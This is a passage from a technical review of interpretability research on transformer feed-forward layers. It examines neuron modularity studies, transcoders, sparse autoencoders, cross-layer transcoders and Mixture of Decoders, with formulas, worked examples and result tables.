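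These results are correlational, since Fedzechkina and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons. Sentences about dogs and cats also share vocabulary, which would produce some overlap in any network that responds to words. Suau and colleagues did intervene, holding a concept's top neurons at the level they typically reach when the concept is present. When they held 60 neurons for "bird", GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with text about an invasion of house sparrows, and when they held 200, it mostly repeated the word "bird". As with other steering results, this doesn't show that the model normally relies on those neurons.

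### Whether the detectors sit together

The study of T5 in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* applied AP to groups. Zhang and colleagues defined 576 narrow abilities, which they call sub-functions, each of them a yes-or-no classification:

- 529 concern word senses. Each uses 100 sentences for one sense of a word and 100 for another.
- 39 concern facts. Each covers one relation, and the neuron has to separate true statements from ones with a swapped name.
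- 8 are language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same.

They scored every neuron in T5's encoder on every sub-function. A neuron that is reliably inactive is also informative, so they scored each neuron again with its activations reversed and kept the higher score. For each sub-function, they counted the top-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer as that sub-function's neurons. They used MoEfication to divide each layer's neurons into 16 groups.

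If groups were unrelated to function, each sub-function's neurons would be spread randomly across the 16 groups. For each group, Zhang and colleagues counted each sub-function's neurons in it, added up the counts over all sub-functions of one kind, and called the group functional if a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. They ran the same test on random groups of the same neurons and on a model with random weights. They also tested Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model related to T5, with 16 experts in each MoE layer. The table shows the percentage of groups that passed.

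| Model | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random weights | Random | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| T5, trained | MoEfication | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |
| Switch, trained | Random | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Switch, trained | Its own experts | 35.4 | 26.0 | 21.9 |

Random grouping accounts for most of the word-sense result. A third of T5's groups pass the test for word senses, but so do a quarter of random groups, so the pass rate alone is not strong evidence for modules. Random grouping accounts for somewhat more than a quarter of the passes for facts and almost none for tasks. T5's groups pass more often than random groups by about 9 groups in 100 for word senses, 15 for facts and 11 for tasks. For each kind of function, most groups fail the test.

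Random groups pass so often because the test treats the sub-functions as independent, and in a trained model they are not. Each sub-function has about 31 top neurons in a layer of 3,072, so if the layer is split into 16 groups, a group should contain roughly 1,000 top neurons by chance, counted over all 529 word-sense problems. It passes with about 95 more than that. One neuron that ranks in the top 1% for a hundred word pairs can supply nearly all of that excess, and whichever group contains it will look functional. With only eight tasks, a single neuron can add at most eight to a group's total, which helps explain why random groups almost never pass there.

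An appendix avoids this problem by testing one sub-function at a time. Random groups then pass at the expected false-alarm rate of 0.1%, while 3% to 4% of T5's groups and 10% to 14% of Switch Transformer's experts pass, so the clustering is real but modest. For a given sub-function, T5 has about one passing group in every two layers. Passing also requires less than the word "functional" suggests. In the layer just described, a group of 192 neurons would pass with only 8 of the 31 top neurons, whatever the other 184 did.

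Some clustering is also expected because MoEfication groups neurons that respond alike, and such neurons tend to predict the same labels. The random control shows that MoEfication's groups are better than arbitrary ones, but it can't show that a group functions as a single unit in the model.

### Damaging the groups

Zhang and colleagues also tested how disturbing T5's groups affected its accuracy. They divided each layer more finely, into 96 groups, and ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the labels of four datasets. Then they added random noise to the activations of the top-ranked groups in the last four layers, where neurons predict task labels best. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of the groups in the whole model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to the level of random guessing.

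For comparison, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the same number of neurons chosen individually for their high scores. Disturbing whole groups did more damage, but only when more than 6% of the neurons received noise. The researchers conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate, so a set of individually high-scoring neurons cannot replace the group. Another possible explanation is that the groups contain low-scoring neurons that the model depends on, since AP ranks neurons by what their activity predicts, not by how much they contribute to the answer.

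The damage also spread to five datasets that were not used to choose the groups. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the result generalises, but if the groups served only the four chosen tasks, the other five should have been largely unaffected. Some spread is expected because the two sets of datasets are similar (both include judging how two sentences relate). The experiment has no task that the groups were expected not to affect, and no comparison with noise in randomly chosen groups. Noise in groups that run on most inputs would presumably harm performance on almost every task. The experiment shows that the groups are important for this family of tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that they have a function of their own.

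In Switch Transformer, Zhang and colleagues controlled the router instead of adding noise, restricting the last four layers either to the experts that counted as functional for a task or to an equal number of other experts. They then trained the model briefly on 128 examples. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 73.23% for the unrestricted model, 74.45% with only the functional experts and 72.78% with only the other experts.

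The functional experts did better than the others on all seven tasks, so the difference probably isn't noise, though on most tasks it is about as large as the variation between runs. It is also small. Barring the functional experts cost less than half a point on average, and on two tasks the model did slightly better without them than with free choice. The brief training adjusted the routers and the experts' output weights, which gave the remaining experts a chance to take over. (Almost half of the average gap between the two restricted versions comes from one task, MNLI, where the scores were 56.24 and 50.94.)

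### When the groups settle during training

To see when this structure appears, Zhang and colleagues trained T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each sub-function, they ranked the groups by average AP and correlated the ranking with the one from the previous copy. The correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups and about 75% for individual neurons. They describe this as a coarse-to-fine process, in which the roles of groups stabilize before those of individual neurons.

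An average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron does, so groups should look stable sooner than individual neurons. The random groups suggest that averaging isn't the whole explanation, because they average just as many neurons as the real groups but settled later. For T5, however, the groups were identified in the finished model and then traced back through training. Grouping neurons that end up alike gives each group an average that stands out from the others, which makes the groups easier to rank consistently. The evidence that groups settle early is therefore weaker for T5 than for Switch Transformer, where the experts exist from the first training step.

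### Removing neurons and checking what survives

The noise experiment on T5 did not test unrelated abilities. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) did so for Mistral 7B in *Modularity in Transformers*. For each of 19 kinds of text, they ranked neurons by how active they were on it compared with general text, then removed the highest-ranked ones until next-token accuracy on that kind of text had fallen by about 20%. They had to remove 3.4% of the neurons on average.

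Some removals were quite selective. Without its biology neurons, the model kept 96% of its accuracy on chemistry text, 98% on physics and at least 99% on code. Removing the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, cut accuracy on professional medicine exam questions to about 65% of its original level. Other removals did not have the intended effect. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, a far larger loss than on philosophy papers, and removing the neurons for court opinions had little effect on law exams.

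Pochinkov and colleagues then compared which neurons different subjects share in the trained Mistral and in a copy with random weights. The overlaps were generally lower in the trained model, except between related subjects, such as different kinds of medical text, where they stayed the same or increased. But the overall pattern was similar in both models. A network with random weights has no abilities, so its overlaps can only reflect the text, for instance the words that two subjects have in common. Part of the pattern in the trained model therefore reflects its input rather than its functions.

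Random neurons are a more common but weaker control. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their link to grammar, changed the part of speech of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%. This shows that the chosen neurons matter for grammar, but neurons that mattered for everything would give the same result. A targeted lesion can easily have a larger effect than a random one. In a test on Gemma-3-1B, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that wiping out the gate weights in the first 13 layers reduced the average length of the model's answers from 27.4 to 1.0, whereas matched random damage raised it to 36.3. The gate weights feed every neuron in those layers, so this result does not make them a module for writing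 long answers.

### Four domains in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these tests, on six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks came from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a separate network in the human brain.

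Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which avoids the main weakness of AP. Each problem comes with a near-identical version that has a different answer, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which call for "are" and "is". The score of neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradientᵢ

where gradientᵢ measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to it. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

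Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons in their combined sets, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. In 10,000 random reshufflings of the domain labels, a gap this large almost never appeared. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone recovered the four domains fairly closely. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, the same analysis separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from each other. Unlike Mistral with random weights, GPT-2 does represent what physical and social words mean, so shared vocabulary alone does not seem to produce the division between kinds of reasoning.

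While the model worked on one task, Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of another task's neurons with those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

| Domain the neurons came from | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
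| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall average loss within a domain depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplied 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Some of those pairs are very similar tasks, such as adding numbers written in digits and adding numbers written in words. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19%, which is still several times the loss across domains.

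So large dense models do contain neurons that matter much more for one broad kind of task than for others. It is less clear whether those neurons form a unit. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23% of their top neurons. The 3.0% overlap between domains is small, but it is about 60 times what two random sets of this size would have, so the domains are far from separate.

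An earlier comparison, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), gave more mixed results. It looked at circuits, the parts of a model that are enough to perform a task. Circuits for grammar-like tasks overlapped with each other no more than with circuits for reasoning and factual recall, but they performed other grammar-like tasks better than reasoning or recall tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that targeted damage can isolate particular language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment are highly entangled.

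### How much depends on the ranking

Results like these can change with the method for picking neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several such findings in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In one representative model, the most selective neurons' responses to a concept and to other text differed by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to find the neurons, but by about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, these neurons did worse on new sentences than neurons picked for made-up concepts. Setting the most selective neuron to a fixed high value spoiled the model's output without introducing the concept.

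Wu and colleagues also removed neurons selective for Chinese or for English and compared the effect with removing equal numbers of random neurons. If the two groups are cleanly separated, each removal should hurt its own language more than the other. Removing Chinese neurons did so in all 17 models, but removing English neurons did so reliably in only 5. These tests ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's loss, much as Han and colleagues did. In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons by how strongly they fired for each language. The English removal then worked in seven models, and the Chinese removal failed in two. A neuron can fire strongly for a language without the model depending on that neuron, and AP, which is also based only on activity, can't distinguish such neurons from those the model depends on.

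Each neuron set in these later studies was selected for one ability and is scattered over many layers, and a neuron can belong to several sets, so none of them is a group in MoEfication's sense. Pochinkov and colleagues compared their selections with MoEfication's groups in Mistral, using 128 groups per layer. The neurons for a subject were more concentrated in a few groups than they were in the model with random weights. The match was weaker in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, while the reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues found were concentrated in the middle-to-late layers of their models.

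## Replacing the layer with a wider one in which few neurons fire

Sorting neurons into groups leaves them unchanged, so it cannot undo superposition. A transcoder is a new, much wider layer that learns to produce the original layer's output from the same input, with only a few of its neurons firing on each token, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the idea its first thorough test, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For an input x, their transcoder computes

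zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

TC(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ + c

This has the same form as an ordinary feed-forward layer, with eᵢ as the key and dᵢ as the value of each hidden neuron. Researchers usually call these neurons features. The constant c is the same for every token. The new layer differs in being wider. For example, the transcoders for Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer.

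To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large body of text and record what goes into the layer and what comes out. The original weights stay fixed while the transcoder's weights change to minimise

‖FFN(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error between the wider layer's output and the original layer's. The second penalizes active features by adding up their activations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, drop the second term and instead use the TopK function, which keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They trained on 8 billion tokens with K set to 32, 64 or 128.

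### The difference from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can have the same architecture, but it is trained to reproduce its own input. When applied to the layer's output y, it minimises ‖y − SAE(y)‖² under a similar limit on active features. It therefore describes the layer's output but not how the layer computed it. If the autoencoder finds a "surname" feature in the output, explaining what activates that feature still requires tracing back through thousands of the original neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

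A transcoder bypasses those neurons. The direct contribution of feature i in one layer to the input of feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but the product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights. Researchers can therefore find from the weights which features are connected in general, then check which connections matter on a particular input.

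Dunefsky and colleagues used this to work out what features in GPT-2 do without looking at the text that activates them. They traced one feature in the ninth layer back to earlier features for semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames, and predicted that it fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The examples that activated it most strongly confirmed the prediction.

They also judged readability directly, rating 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, too small a difference to favour either method. But 16 of the readable autoencoder features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder features.

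### Skip transcoders

Part of what a feed-forward layer does is close to a plain linear map, and a transcoder has to spend features on imitating it. Paulo and colleagues therefore add a separate linear path, or skip connection:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

They compared autoencoders, transcoders and skip transcoders with an automated test. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from 40 examples, then used the description to distinguish text that activated the feature from text that did not. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average score and the rise in next-token loss when the sparse version's output replaces the original output, both in percent.

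| Model | K | Score: autoencoder | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss rise: autoencoder | Loss rise: transcoder | Loss rise: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
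| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Most of the gain in readability on Pythia-160M comes from imitating the layer instead of reconstructing its output. The lower loss comes from the skip connection, since the plain transcoder did worse than the autoencoder in both tests. The plain transcoder also did worse with K = 64 than with K = 32, although more active features should help, which suggests that results vary quite a bit between single training runs. The loss comparison gives the autoencoder an advantage, because its input is the output it has to reproduce. For the same reason, it can't replace the layer, which has to run first.

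These scores are averages over about 500 features, so many individual features could still be unclear. Ye and colleagues found 23 unclear features out of 50 in a Gemma transcoder. The skip connection's matrix, W_skip, is dense and has no units, so whatever part of the computation it takes over has no description. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting W_skip to future work.

### The limit of K vectors

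With only K features active, a transcoder's output on each token is a combination of K fixed vectors plus a constant. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that this confines the output to a K-dimensional subspace. GPT-2's layers write 768-dimensional vectors, so with K = 32 the transcoder can write only its constant in the other 736 dimensions. Different tokens can use different sets of K vectors, but the limit applies to each token.

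Limiting how many features can fire can make the new layer's output less accurate. For example, suppose outputs are two-dimensional and there are two features, which write (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the original layer's output is (3, 4) and K is 2, both features can fire, and strengths of 3 and 4 reproduce the output exactly. If K is 1, only one can fire, and the best choice is the second feature at strength 4, which gives (0, 4) and leaves an error of length 3.

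Adding a third feature that writes (0.6, 0.8) removes the error, because that feature alone reproduces (3, 4) at strength 5. But if the first two features stood for French text and legal text, the third stands for French legal text in one particular mixture. The transcoder is now more accurate at small K because it stores a combination of two concepts as a separate feature.

Oldfield and colleagues replaced layers in four models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that transcoders lose accuracy when K is small. Their alternative, Mixture of Decoders, uses linear experts as units instead of single vectors, and it kept the loss lower at every K they tested. The skip connection also helps, because K doesn't limit the linear path.

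### Feature splitting and memorised inputs

Large transcoders learn features that are narrower than the concepts people have in mind. Researchers call this feature splitting. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues with the word "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be, and found none. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew. The researchers had to group related features by hand to describe what the model was doing.

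A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. A feature for US cities may not fire on New York because New York has its own feature, so switching off the general feature would miss the most prominent case. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders and skip transcoders show about as much absorption as autoencoders.

Narrow features are more than an inconvenience if the original layer doesn't use them. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen. The original layer in its example computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs the same point, with ones in the first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere.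 The transcoder learned a new feature, absent from the original layer, that activates on this point and produces the correct output. This takes one active feature instead of three.

Both layers give the right answer on the repeated point, so the difference can't be detected from the error on the training data. Olah proposes also comparing how the two layers' outputs respond to small changes in the input. Adding this comparison to the training objective largely removed the memorised feature in the toy model, but it isn't known whether it would do so in a language model. Olah also expects that a transcoder shouldn't match these responses perfectly, because superposition blurs them in the original layer.

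Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this in real models, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Transcoders trained on such models instead have many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, like the entries of an addition table.

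### Cross-layer transcoders

Several layers in a row often strengthen the same concept, and if each layer has its own transcoder, each one needs its own copy of the feature. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the copies with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(m) lists the feature activations at layer m, the imitation of layer ℓ's output is

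ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(m→ℓ) a(m), summed over all layers m up to ℓ

where each column of W(m→ℓ) is the vector that one feature writes to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a penalty on active features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at the first layer.

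Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. An average of 88 features were active per token, and the reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features, 235 of them active on an average token, had an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model at once, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts by testing only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, errors that look small in one layer add up over a whole model.

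A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the model's answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt through features alone. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders that had the same total number of features. Cross-layer transcoders have more parameters per feature, but they still generally did better, though not dramatically, when Lindsey and colleagues compared the two types on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of transcoder parameters. Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not improve the replacement score, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect this is because the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers.

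Letting transcoder features write to later layers can also hide steps that the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder can reproduce the network's behaviour with direct paths from input to output that skip the intermediate steps. This happens partly because the training penalty on a feature depends on the joint length of all the vectors it writes, so letting an active feature write to one more layer usually adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature there.

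### What the replacement leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues add the remaining error back. For a given prompt, they compute the difference between the original layer's output and the imitation's, and include it as an extra term so that the total matches the original exactly. The error term has no description, and the analysis does not explain where it comes from. When they gave Haiku a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, and they could not trace why the model refused.

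The method also takes the attention patterns as given. If a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to the correct option, the features show that the information came from that option but not how the model identified it as correct.

A replacement can match the original model exactly on one prompt and still react differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the replacement and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. This limits how well the replacement predicts how an edit will affect the real model, which matters to anyone who wants to use features for control.

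### A model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model with a known list of correct units, which can be compared with the learned ones. Ordinary language models have no such list. Their model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations contribute to its output for a given token. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly readable. In a test much like that of Paulo and colleagues, descriptions of them were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% in an ordinary model with the same loss.

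Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and K = 8, like the layer itself. For each neuron, they compared the vector it writes with the vectors of the learned features and found the most similar one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also reproduced the layer's output more accurately, with a normalised error of 0.01 compared with 0.038.

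The autoencoder is given the layer's output, which is exactly the kind of sum it assumes, so the transcoder's better results may not be due simply to its having the same form as the layer it imitates. The transcoder still did much better when Korznikov and colleagues changed K to 4 or 16 and when they limited the active features in other ways. Predicting the output from the input seems to rule out features that merely fit the output well.

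The transcoder did not recover the layer's units closely. An average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, although the average may combine some neurons that the transcoder recovered well with others that it missed. The closest of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score about 0.24. The transcoder had the right width and K, which nobody knows for a real model, and its error was only 1%, so a low error is weak evidence that the units are right.

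A model this small can show which method is better at finding sparse units when they exist, but not whether the dense layers of large models contain such units or whether the better method's advantage would be as large there. The small model's neurons respond to wording patterns, the states of characters and simple story conventions, and Korznikov and colleagues note that it lacks abstract reasoning and world knowledge.

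Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test superposition. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and linked each dense neuron to the sparse neurons that were active at the same time. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's links. One dense neuron was linked to sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. Compressing many specialised neurons into fewer produced polysemantic ones, as the theory predicts.

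They also trained 35 versions of the model with different widths and values of K. According to the curve they fitted to the losses, making a layer about 2.3 times as wide compensates for reducing K from 64 to 8. A small K may therefore reduce accuracy only modestly when the whole model is trained under that limit, rather than having a sparse layer fitted to it afterwards.

### The case for the original neurons

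The neurons a model already has need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers dismissed them too early, partly because earlier comparisons wrongly treated each coordinate of the layer's output as a neuron. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from all the hidden neurons. Using the hidden activations instead made the circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

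The rest of the improvement came from a better way of estimating which neurons matter. Like Han and colleagues, they score each neuron by the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence, multiplied by a gradient. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two versions, but it took ten backward passes and gave noisy results. Their method, RelP, needs one pass through a simplified model, in which the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of Swish keep their values from the current input. Where a gated neuron multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient through each so that the total credit stays the same.

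Neurons were ranked on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and the result was tested on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's choice of verb, and removing them almost eliminated its preference for the right form. With integrated gradients, neurons had still performed somewhat worse than autoencoder features, so the result depends on the attribution method as well as on the neurons.

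This test also doesn't settle how neurons compare with transcoders, because it didn't include transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons by how strongly they fired, not by their effect on the answer. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They found that transcoder features did better than neurons when fewer than 24 units were used, but they ranked both by how much their activations varied. Neurons might have done better in either study with a ranking like RelP.

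Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP selected 257 neurons, after the researchers had excluded 12 by hand. Their six clusters contain only the 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed most meaningful. Some individual neurons had a clear role. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to cluster and describe them.

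## Replacing the layer with thousands of small linear experts

Oldfield and colleagues avoid the transcoder's limit of K fixed vectors per token by making each unit a linear map, whose output changes with the input. Their Mixture of Decoders has a dense hidden layer of the original size and tens of thousands of experts, each with its own matrix that maps the hidden layer to an output. A router selects K experts for each token.

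### The formula and its short form

For an input x, the layer computes

z = φ(Eᵀx)

a = TopK(Gᵀx)

y = Σₙ aₙ Wₙᵀz

The matrix E produces the hidden vector z, which has as many entries (H) as the original layer has neurons. Nothing forces these entries to be zero. The activation function φ is the same as in the original layer. The router G gives each of the N experts a score, and TopK keeps the K largest scores. Wₙ is the H × O matrix of expert n, where O is the width of the output.

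Storing a separate matrix for every expert would take N × H × O parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the largest model that Oldfield and colleagues tested, H is 8,192, O is 3,072 and N is about 86,000, which comes to 2.16 trillion parameters for a single layer of a model with 3 billion. They therefore build every expert from one shared matrix D:

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ)

Here diag(cₙ) is a matrix with the entries of the vector cₙ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying D by it scales each column of D by the corresponding entry of cₙ. Each expert now has only O multipliers of its own, so the parameter count falls to O × (N + H), or about 289 million for Llama. With the router and E, the whole layer has 604 million parameters.

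The shared matrix also makes the layer quick to compute. Write * for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The output of one expert is

Wₙᵀz = diag(cₙ) Dᵀz = cₙ * (Dᵀz)

The factor Dᵀz is the same for every expert, so it can come out of the sum:

y = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) * (Dᵀz) = (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz)

where C is the matrix whose rows are the vectors cₙ. The layer never has to build an expert's matrix. It computes one shared output, Dᵀz, adds up the multipliers of the active experts, and multiplies the two results.

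This derivation doesn't depend on how z is computed, so the method also works for gated layers. Only the hidden vector changes, to ψ(E₂ᵀx) * (Eᵀx), where ψ is a function such as Swish and E₂ holds the gate weights. Oldfield and colleagues point out that the hidden part of an ordinary gated layer is already a mixture of linear experts. Each neuron's gate scales a matrix built from a single column of E, so each expert is a rank-one linear map, the simplest kind.

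### A worked example

Take a layer with two hidden neurons, two output coordinates and two experts. Let z = (1, 2), and let the rows of D be (1, 0) and (1, 1). The shared output is

Dᵀz = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (3, 2)

Expert 1 has the multipliers c₁ = (1, 1), so it passes the shared output on unchanged. Expert 2 has c₂ = (0.5, 2), which halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. If the router gives the experts the weights a = (1, 0.5), the combined multipliers are

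Cᵀa = 1·(1, 1) + 0.5·(0.5, 2) = (1.25, 2)

and the output is (1.25 × 3, 2 × 2) = (3.75, 4).

Computing with the separate matrices gives the same answer. The rows of W₂ are (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2), so W₂ᵀz = (1.5, 4), and the weight of 0.5 scales this to a contribution of (0.75, 2). Expert 1 contributes (3, 2), so deleting either expert leaves exactly the other's contribution.

### Why each expert has full rank

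The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can cover. Oldfield and colleagues prove that every expert, D diag(cₙ), has the same rank as D, provided that none of its multipliers is zero. The diagonal matrix diag(cₙ) is then invertible, because dividing by each multiplier undoes the scaling, and multiplying by an invertible matrix never changes a matrix's rank.

D has the same shape as the original layer's second matrix, so each expert can cover as many output directions as the original layer. In the trained layers, the experts' average rank was about 99% of the maximum for all four models.

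With K experts active, the output for a given token is a combination of the K vectors cₙ * (Dᵀz). These vectors change with z, so the same few experts can write in very different directions on different tokens, whereas a transcoder would need new features to do this.

The proof doesn't establish how much the experts differ. If they all had the same multipliers, they would be 86,000 copies of one matrix, but each would still have full rank.

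### Accuracy compared with transcoders

Oldfield and colleagues replaced layers in four models, training each replacement on 480 million tokens of web text to reproduce the original layer's output. Each replacement had the same number of parameters as an ordinary transcoder and was about eight times the size of the original layer.

| Model | Transcoder features | Experts | Parameters in the replacement |
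|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 24,576 | 21,490 | 37.7 million |
| Pythia-410M | 32,768 | 28,658 | 67.1 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 65,536 | 57,330 | 268 million |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98,304 | 86,015 | 604 million |

Replacing the layer with a Mixture of Decoders gave lower next-token loss than replacing it with a transcoder or a skip transcoder at every K, even though the skip transcoders had slightly more parameters. The gap was widest at small K, because the transcoders got worse as K fell while the Mixture of Decoders stayed about as accurate. Its normalised reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's. The same pattern appeared in 48 more replacements trained at other depths.

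The difference also showed in generated text. Oldfield and colleagues gave modified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia-410M the first four words of each of 512 web pages and compared the next 32 tokens with those from the unmodified models. The test is demanding because one changed word can alter everything after it. The Mixture of Decoders matched the original text far more often than the other methods. In the eight printed examples for Pythia-410M, it reproduced the original continuation seven times and the transcoder did so three times. For GPT-2, the counts were four and zero.

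All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. *Beyond Neuron-Level Sparsity*, a summary by one of the researchers (Chrysos, 2026), still gives 3 billion parameters as the largest size tested.

The comparison is also less even than the matching values of K suggest, because K counts only the active experts, while every token also uses the whole dense hidden layer, which has 8,192 neurons in Llama. The formula can also reproduce the original layer exactly. If a single expert were always on at constant strength, with all its multipliers at 1, the output would be Dᵀz, and E and D could take the values of the original weights. The error would then be zero without using the other 86,000 experts. A transcoder with a small K can't reproduce the layer this way.

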